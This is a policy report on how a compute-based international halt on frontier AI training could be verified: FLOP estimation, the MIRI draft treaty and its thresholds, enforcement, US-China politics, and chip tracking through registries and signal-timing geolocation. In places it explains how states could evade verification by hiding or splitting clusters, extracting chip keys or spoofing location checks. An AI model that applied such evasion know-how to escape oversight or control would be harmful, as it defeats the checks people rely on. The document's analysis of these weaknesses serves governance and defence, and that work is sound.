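# Verifying a compute-based halt on frontier AI training, and how the EU AI Act would fit one

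## Training compute and what a verifier must establish

A compute-based halt is a proposed ban on training artificial intelligence (AI) models with more than a stated amount of computation. It would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but not to smaller ones. Supporters argue that further gains in capability could lead to catastrophic misuse or a loss of human control over AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, explains how the EU already uses training compute to regulate models rather than ban them. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then meet extra testing, reporting and security requirements.

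A ban works only if outsiders can tell when somebody breaks it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak verification would make the parties less afraid of detection and give each more reason to cheat early in case the others did. The verifier, whether an international agency, a rival government or a regulator, has to measure computation that someone else performed on machines it does not own.

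### Training, post-training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a procedure for combining them with an input text to predict what comes next. Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicting each next one, and software adjusts the parameters after every batch to make the predictions slightly better. In post-training, developers then refine the model's skills and behaviour with worked examples, human ratings or problems that a computer can mark. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

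Pre-training has usually taken most of the computation. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small open model, lists about 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training, 12,000 for an intermediate stage and 4,000 for post-training, which was less than 2 per cent of the total. The proportions vary a good deal. Erben and colleagues describe developers who add large amounts of computation to an existing model through post-training, so a limit on pre-training alone would be easy to avoid.

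All of this work mainly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and the same chips do it. Post-training even includes inference, since the model has to produce answers before anyone can score them. According to the *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that advocates a halt, most chips that run AI can also train it. A state that bans large training runs therefore needs a way to check an operator's claim that it is only doing inference.

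That claim will often be true. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that inference takes up the majority of AI computation, even though a single training run needs vastly more than a single answer. An older estimate from Amazon's cloud division put inference's share at 90 per cent. A building full of AI chips therefore has an ordinary commercial explanation. Some manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, which would probably be poor at pre-training, but MIRI warns that a determined state might use them for it anyway. MIRI would prefer chips deliberately designed to be incapable of training.

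### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and confusing this rate with the total causes much of the confusion in this field.

One estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

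The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) thus takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula ignores some details. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and only those should count. Very long texts add operations that the formula leaves out. The error is often small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

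The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No training run reaches this peak, because chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting for earlier steps to finish. The fraction of peak speed they achieve, called utilisation, is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. A training run on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation for 10 million seconds, a little under four months, would use 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

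By these formulas, those 10,000 chips would finish the 100-billion-parameter model in about 17 days, and a tenth as many would finish it in just under six months. A verifier who knows how many chips a site holds therefore knows only how fast the site could approach a limit, and must still find out how long the chips worked on one model.

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods of estimating training compute usually agree to within a factor of two, even where analysts have to guess some inputs. A gap of nearly that size appears in *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one kind of language model into another. *BYOD* estimated that training a model named LLaDA took about 77,500 chip-hours, using the parameter formula and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, while LLaDA's developers had reported 130,000. A utilisation of 24 per cent would close the gap, though the paper treats that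 figure as a check on the formula and not as a measurement.

Numerical precision adds to the uncertainty. Chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and an outsider may not know which a developer used. In the hardware example above, an outsider who knew only the chip count and the dates, and assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 60 per cent utilisation to be safe, would estimate 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the true figure. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method, asks for accuracy within 30 per cent and counts every operation equally whatever its precision. That accuracy standard is for developers with full access to their own records. An outsider's estimate will be less accurate, so a limit meant to hold against cheating needs a margin for error.

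The rules must also specify which operations count toward a model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines require a developer to include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. The developer may leave out failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. These rules are sensible for classifying products, but under a halt, developers could use each exclusion to keep computation out of the count.

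Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique, and does not require developers to reveal a model's design or the size of its dataset, which they guard more closely than their chip usage. However, the parameter method can separate two jobs that share a chip, which the hardware method cannot, and developers can apply it before training starts. Asking for both figures gives regulators an easy way to check for false reports. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of one. This check could miss smaller understatements, as well as two false figures that agree with each other.

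### Why control computation

Training a model takes computation, data and algorithms, and the case for controlling computation rests largely on how hard the other two are to control. Once an algorithm or dataset is public, people can copy and share it with almost no effort, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them too, so a halt on training does nothing about models already in circulation.

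A chip can do only one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Its speed is published, so a verifier can use a count of chips to calculate the most training they could do. Skilled researchers also matter to AI progress, but nobody has a comparable measure of talent, and civil liberties rightly restrict how governments may control researchers.

Verifying a compute-based halt helps only if reaching the frontier takes large amounts of computation, as it has so far. Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew some 350 million-fold in 13 years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so frontier training ended up in places that are hard to miss. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts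 before cooling, and its owner needs permits, power lines and a very large building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s in one cluster by July 2024.

Chip production is also very concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so a verifier could start at a handful of factories.

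There are serious objections to governing AI through compute. Sastry and colleagues, who favour it on balance, concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it. Spreading training over many sites would make detection harder still. Critics of licensing for large-scale computation warn that it would entrench the biggest companies, and the records a regulator collects would attract spies. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and a weakening one, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

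Measuring capability directly would avoid the last problem and may be the better tool for many regulatory purposes, but it comes too late for a halt because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and a verifier can, at least in principle, track it during the run.

### What counts as verification

Arms control verification does not require certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a similar aim of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites: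 "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, with the risk of early detection as a deterrent. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) adds that monitoring generally means gathering information, while verification is a political judgement about compliance and will never be perfect.

Under a halt, a significant breach is a training run above the limit, and "in time" means before the run has produced a model that somebody can copy. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a figure chosen here only for illustration, then by the hardware formula 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would cross it in 29 days, and 100,000 would cross it in three. An inspector who visited every three months could miss either run entirely. The verifier therefore needs to know where the chips are, and have some control over them, before any forbidden run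 starts.

### Three tasks for the verifier

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory base their account of verification on the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to break the agreement must be under control. Chips can escape control in different ways, and the verifier has a separate task for each.

- **Bring new chips under control.** Every newly made chip that could contribute to a breach has to go from the factory into a monitored facility.
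- **Find existing chips that are hidden.** States would declare most of their chips on joining the agreement. The verifier has to find whatever they left out, and then monitor it or dismantle it.
- **Make sure controlled chips are not misused.** No monitored facility may carry out a forbidden run. If other checks leave doubt, the verifier can have the chips switched off.

The tasks depend on one another. If the verifier tracks every new chip, it needs to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began; otherwise, the search has to continue indefinitely. A verifier also learns nothing about undeclared sites by watching declared ones, however closely. Baker recounts that the early nuclear safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection, and governments greatly strengthened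 the system afterwards.

Proposals for AI have a similar bias. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight and found far more attention to the misuse of controlled chips than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Yet they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a breach shrinks, because a smaller run needs fewer chips and a less conspicuous building, while registered chips are no harder to monitor. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, leaves out consumer graphics chips, and does not ask how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so verification may become difficult sooner than they estimate. Even with these omissions, it shows that the choice of compute limit affects enforcement as well as safety. A lower limit rules out more dangerous models but makes violations easier to hide, since they require fewer chips.

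## Proposals to halt large training runs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter gave no figure for computation, and no major developer stopped. Later that year *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, proposed a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement did not set a measurable limit, which inspectors would need to enforce a ban.

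### Four proposals and their thresholds

Four proposals from 2025 describe ways to halt large training runs. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, records of where chips go, and legal controls on making and selling them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would rely on security features in the chips and a handful of hardware companies, and would make developers legally liable for the most dangerous systems. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), as Aguirre describes it, would send all frontier development through a single international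 body.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in all four proposals. Each proposal sets a prohibition threshold, above which nobody may train a model. Three also set a lower monitoring threshold, above which a developer needs approval or a licence. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Approval or licence needed above | Limit on post-training | Limit on computing speed |
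|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents registered and monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability, at any FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP per second, licensed above 10^17 |
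| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP per second, licensed above 10^18 |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^25 FLOP, is the least firm because they mention it as an example from existing regulatory proposals and do not argue for it.

A speed limit of 10^17 FLOP per second is equivalent to about 100 H100 chips, and one of 10^20 to about 100,000. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would stop a developer before the limit on total computation did. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and is meant instead to restrict how fast a finished AI system can run.

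The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because the proposals are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre wants his cap to stop a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool that probably would not prevent human-level AI from causing serious harm unless the limit were quite low, and he leaves that problem to liability and safety rules. Scher and colleagues want to halt development earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so they need a much lower threshold.

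A lower compute threshold also makes cheating easier. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, while 100,000 H100s would take more than nine months to reach 10^27.

### How the MIRI agreement would work

The United States and China would govern the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that other powerful states could join later. The Council would need consensus for any new measure, so either country could block one. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The head of this body could change a compute threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

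Scher and colleagues do not expect either country to rely on an international body's findings. Each would use its own intelligence services for verification, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. The START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, also left each side to check the other. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, needs a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

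The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption for something it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body can stop the run if the model starts to show worrying abilities.
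- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A developer could not lower its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, because the draft gives no discount for low precision.

Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Since no treaty can recall those copies, the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. It also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because a limit on computation does not prevent efficiency gains.

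Companies could still run their existing models for customers, factories could still make AI chips, and researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as drug discovery. Owners would keep their chips, but within 120 days they would have to house every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre, meaning one whose chips are on the verifying body's register. A large data centre could stay where it is, under monitoring. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

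The halt has no end date and could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI from then on.

They do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and sketch one possible path:

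1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on AI, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. Their officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres every year and give notice of major training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test the verification methods on each other.
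4. The full agreement takes effect and other states join.

Two further stages cover the research needed during the halt and the eventual, careful development of superintelligence. This order follows the history of arms control, where governments usually built up transparency before they accepted limits. But it is slow, and according to the proposal, verification gets harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and secret facilities become more likely.

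### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a limit on training computation that looked safe with the algorithms of 2025 and left some room for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times their limit.

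They want this margin because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. If it is too low, the world loses some useful AI until the Council raises it, but if it is too high, somebody may train a model that nobody can control. Algorithms and data also keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable in later years than in 2025. By that reasoning, governments signing the agreement today might need a figure below 10^24. To keep a limit current, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation.

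Governments have accepted limits below their existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START in 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Those treaties required states to give up weapons they already had, whereas the MIRI draft would prevent new models above 10^24 FLOP but leave existing ones in use and no less capable.

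The paper calls its numbers best guesses that need further study. Even a rough number has an advantage over a phrase such as "dangerous AI", because the parties cannot argue about what the number means. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### The 16-chip limit

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered, so its authors had to check what somebody could do with one. The hardware formula gives the answer. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform

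16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time needed to reach it:

- 10^22 FLOP takes about 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or 18 days.
- 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years.

Using assumptions more favourable to a cheater (8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation), Scher and colleagues calculate that a small unregistered cluster would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the prohibition threshold in two years. They accept that its owner could pass the monitoring threshold undetected. They aim to prevent runs above the prohibition threshold, and a run of two to five years on one small cluster is impractical.

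The agreement is weaker on further training of existing models, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. By the same calculation, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about six months at 40 per cent utilisation, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. Somebody with a legal, unregistered cluster could therefore download a powerful model and train it further than the agreement allows, without building or hiding a data centre.

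A lower limit would narrow this gap, and the paper mentions eight chips as a possibility, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the existing limit affects few private individuals. To stop owners from declaring a large cluster as several small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together on a task. A later addition caps a cluster's total memory to hinder training spread over many small sites.

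### What follows a breach

If the United States suspected that China was hiding a data centre, it would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agreed, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

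If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state that takes such action must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors.

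These procedures would work better against a small country than against China or the United States, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory, and neither would be likely to vote for a finding against itself. That leaves sanctions or force. The draft lets a state use force on credible evidence, with the Council reviewing the action afterwards. But a nuclear power may not believe another's threat to launch an air strike on its data centres, and carrying out the threat could start a war.

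The procedure is also too slow for large clusters. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, before the deadline for China's explanation. The procedure can catch only a slower run on fewer chips, or a data centre that has not yet started training.

A country could also leave the treaty with a year's notice, during which it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty that requires so much of a departing member, and they concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as remote switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips.

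### Where the politics stands

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the July conference version of their paper that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), the bill would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek similar bans abroad through international agreements and export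 controls.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a model can do, not by the computation used to train it, so officials could apply the definition only to a model that already exists.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. President Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

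The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Before their leaders met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two sides then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes both governments, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the same talks an "AI Dialogue". The stated purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

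The governments also agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In late November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported a further agreement, reached in Shenzhen, that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies.

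These steps resemble the joint declaration and the communication channels in the first two stages of the MIRI plan. They do not yet help anyone verify a halt, because a verifier would need the second stage's lists of data centres and advance notice of training runs. An exchange of views does not commit either government to provide them.

### Objections to a halt

Many people doubt that rivals would join a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a partial halt would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join if the United States and China did so together, because only members could buy AI chips and non-members would risk sanctions. Aguirre adds that states sometimes decline a weapon out of self-interest.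 He notes that no army has built a force of cloned soldiers, though it is probably possible. He concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technology they strongly want.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main model for the proposed agreement, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so their agreement would have to work better than the treaty has. Whether it could depends heavily on whether the US and Chinese governments believe a superintelligence can be controlled. If both conclude that nobody could control one, neither gains by cheating. A government that expects to control one has a strong motive to cheat, which inspections cannot remove,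 though they can raise the risk of getting caught.

Inspections could also leak secrets. Foreign officials would see training code and data worth a great deal to competitors, and some of the chips belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away, requires logs of their access to data, and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Intrusive inspection has precedents. Under START, the two sides shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaking what they learn.

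The comparison with arms control is weaker at the data centre. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but could not enter the factory. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching a data centre from outside would be enough. But an inspector inside might remember a useful training method, which a rival could then use without copying any files. Scher and colleagues count such leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Lighter checks at military sites would reduce the risk of leaks, but would leave less certainty about what the chips there are doing.

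Another objection is that the enforcers would have too much power. Two governments would decide who may train large models, where chips may go and which research is legal, and they could amend the agreement without other members' consent. They could also monitor researchers' employment and interview them about their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. They also point out that democracies already accept some intrusions, such as the two resident inspectors the US government keeps at every commercial nuclear power plant.

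Aguirre's design would need less surveillance, since regulators would deal mainly with a few large companies and could collect only data on chip usage. He also suggests that several authorities could share control of the chips, so that none could switch them off alone. This is a more direct answer than the comparison with an uncontrolled race, which persuades only people who already think superintelligence is near. Under the MIRI draft, a state outside the Council would have little protection if the two founders agreed to treat it unfairly.

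Finally, a halt would forgo benefits. Scher and colleagues list useful AI that nobody would build, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead in AI. Existing models and specialised systems would still provide some benefits, but a halt of several decades would mean large losses. They justify these losses by the risk of extinction, which many experts put at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower. Somebody who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller, or expects advanced AI to save many lives, could reasonably reject a halt.

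The paper argues that a more moderate critic, who accepts a halt in principle but would wait for clearer signs of danger, may get those signs too late. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough. Verifiers must also control what existing models are used for, which is harder and more intrusive. The paper said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and if that judgement no longer holds, the agreement as drafted has a serious gap, because it lets existing models keep running.

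## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

New AI chips are easiest to track early in production, when only a handful of companies are involved. Tracking gets harder once finished chips leave the factory and pass through assemblers, distributors and resellers.

### The route of one chip

The first stage is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. A verifier could list every EUV machine and its location with help from ASML, the Dutch government and the chipmakers that buy the machines. The list would not show how many chips each machine had printed, but a missing machine could be an early sign of a secret factory.

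TSMC then usually makes the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. If TSMC and the Taiwanese government agreed, inspectors could count the wafers going in and the working chips coming out. Every wafer yields some faulty chips, so a factory could hide output by reporting good chips as faulty. Inspectors would need to test the rejects or watch workers destroy them.

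Next, a packaging plant mounts the logic chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. TSMC dominates this step too, and only three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If the memory makers shared their sales records, a verifier could check TSMC's figures against them. For example, if each chip takes six stacks and the plant received 600,000, it could have finished up to 100,000 chips. If it declared only 80,000, it would have to account for the other 120,000 stacks.

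Server makers then build the packaged chips into computers, often eight to a machine. A verifier could match the serial numbers entering and leaving each assembly plant, but it would need help from assemblers, distributors and customs services in many countries. The chip designer's accounts are not enough to show who ends up with the chips. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, companies such as Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler.

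Finally, the data centre's operator installs the server and reports which chips it contains, and inspectors can check the report on site. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, so the verifier must also track chips in warehouses and in transit.

### How a chip registry works

A chip registry is a database of chips, their owners and their locations. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which data-centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry whenever a chip changed hands. They think governments could set this up in less than a year. The hard part is starting the registry, because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. The first entries would have to come from the owners' declarations.

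Each chip needs an identifier that is hard to fake. Anyone can move a label from one machine to another, so a private key is better. This is a secret number stored inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages in a way no other chip can copy. Nvidia's H100 already has one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state.

Inspectors would check the registry by visiting sites and looking for a random sample of the listed chips. If an operator has removed 80 chips from a site that should hold 10,000, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If someone instead took one chip from each of 80 such sites, the same check would have only a 3 per cent chance of detecting the loss at any one site, and the operator could blame a single missing chip on a clerical error. Where visits are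 too infrequent, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded perimeters to stop chips leaving between inspections.

The registry also needs strict rules for chips that break or disappear. If an operator could remove a chip from the registry just by reporting it as scrap, that would be the easiest way to steal one. The verifier should therefore witness the chip's destruction or collect its remains. A lost chip is a more serious problem, because AI chips look much like other computer equipment from a distance. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments would have to guard AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials.

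### Why track chips and not buildings

Many proposals for governing AI would instead have a verifier register large data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying mainly on chip tracking, partly because a state could split a forbidden training run among many sites. They describe a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than a single site, a government determined to cheat could afford it, and each site would be much easier to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires a verifier to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

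Registering buildings would also cover too much. More than 80 per cent of data centre power goes to work other than AI, according to 2024 figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. Some data centres house classified government networks, and states would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to them. Inspectors who did get in would end up looking for AI chips anyway.

Their remaining argument is that the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas companies can build data centres almost anywhere. This is persuasive for new chips, but not for chips that left the factory before tracking began, which a verifier can find only through records, informants or a search for the buildings that house them.

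### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time, so several proposals would have chips prove their location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server can be at most

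d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 km. If somebody sold a chip to a company in Singapore and then moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its reply could not reach a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. They arise because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the maximum distance. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of every server that gets a quick reply.

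The main weakness is that someone could extract the key and put another machine near the server to respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips with good enough protection to take at least two years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. Alternatively, engineers could fit existing chips with a separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof case, though somebody would first have to find the chips. The processor and case might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

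The method works better for export controls than for a halt. To enforce an export ban, officials need to know whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, and locating it to within several hundred kilometres is often enough. Under a halt, the verifier needs to know whether the chip is still in its declared building. An operator could move it to a secret site across the city and still pass the test. A server inside the data centre could locate the chip much more precisely, but the verifier would need access to the site to install and protect the server. An operator can also disconnect a chip, so the verifier would have to treat a chip that stops responding as a reason to inspect.

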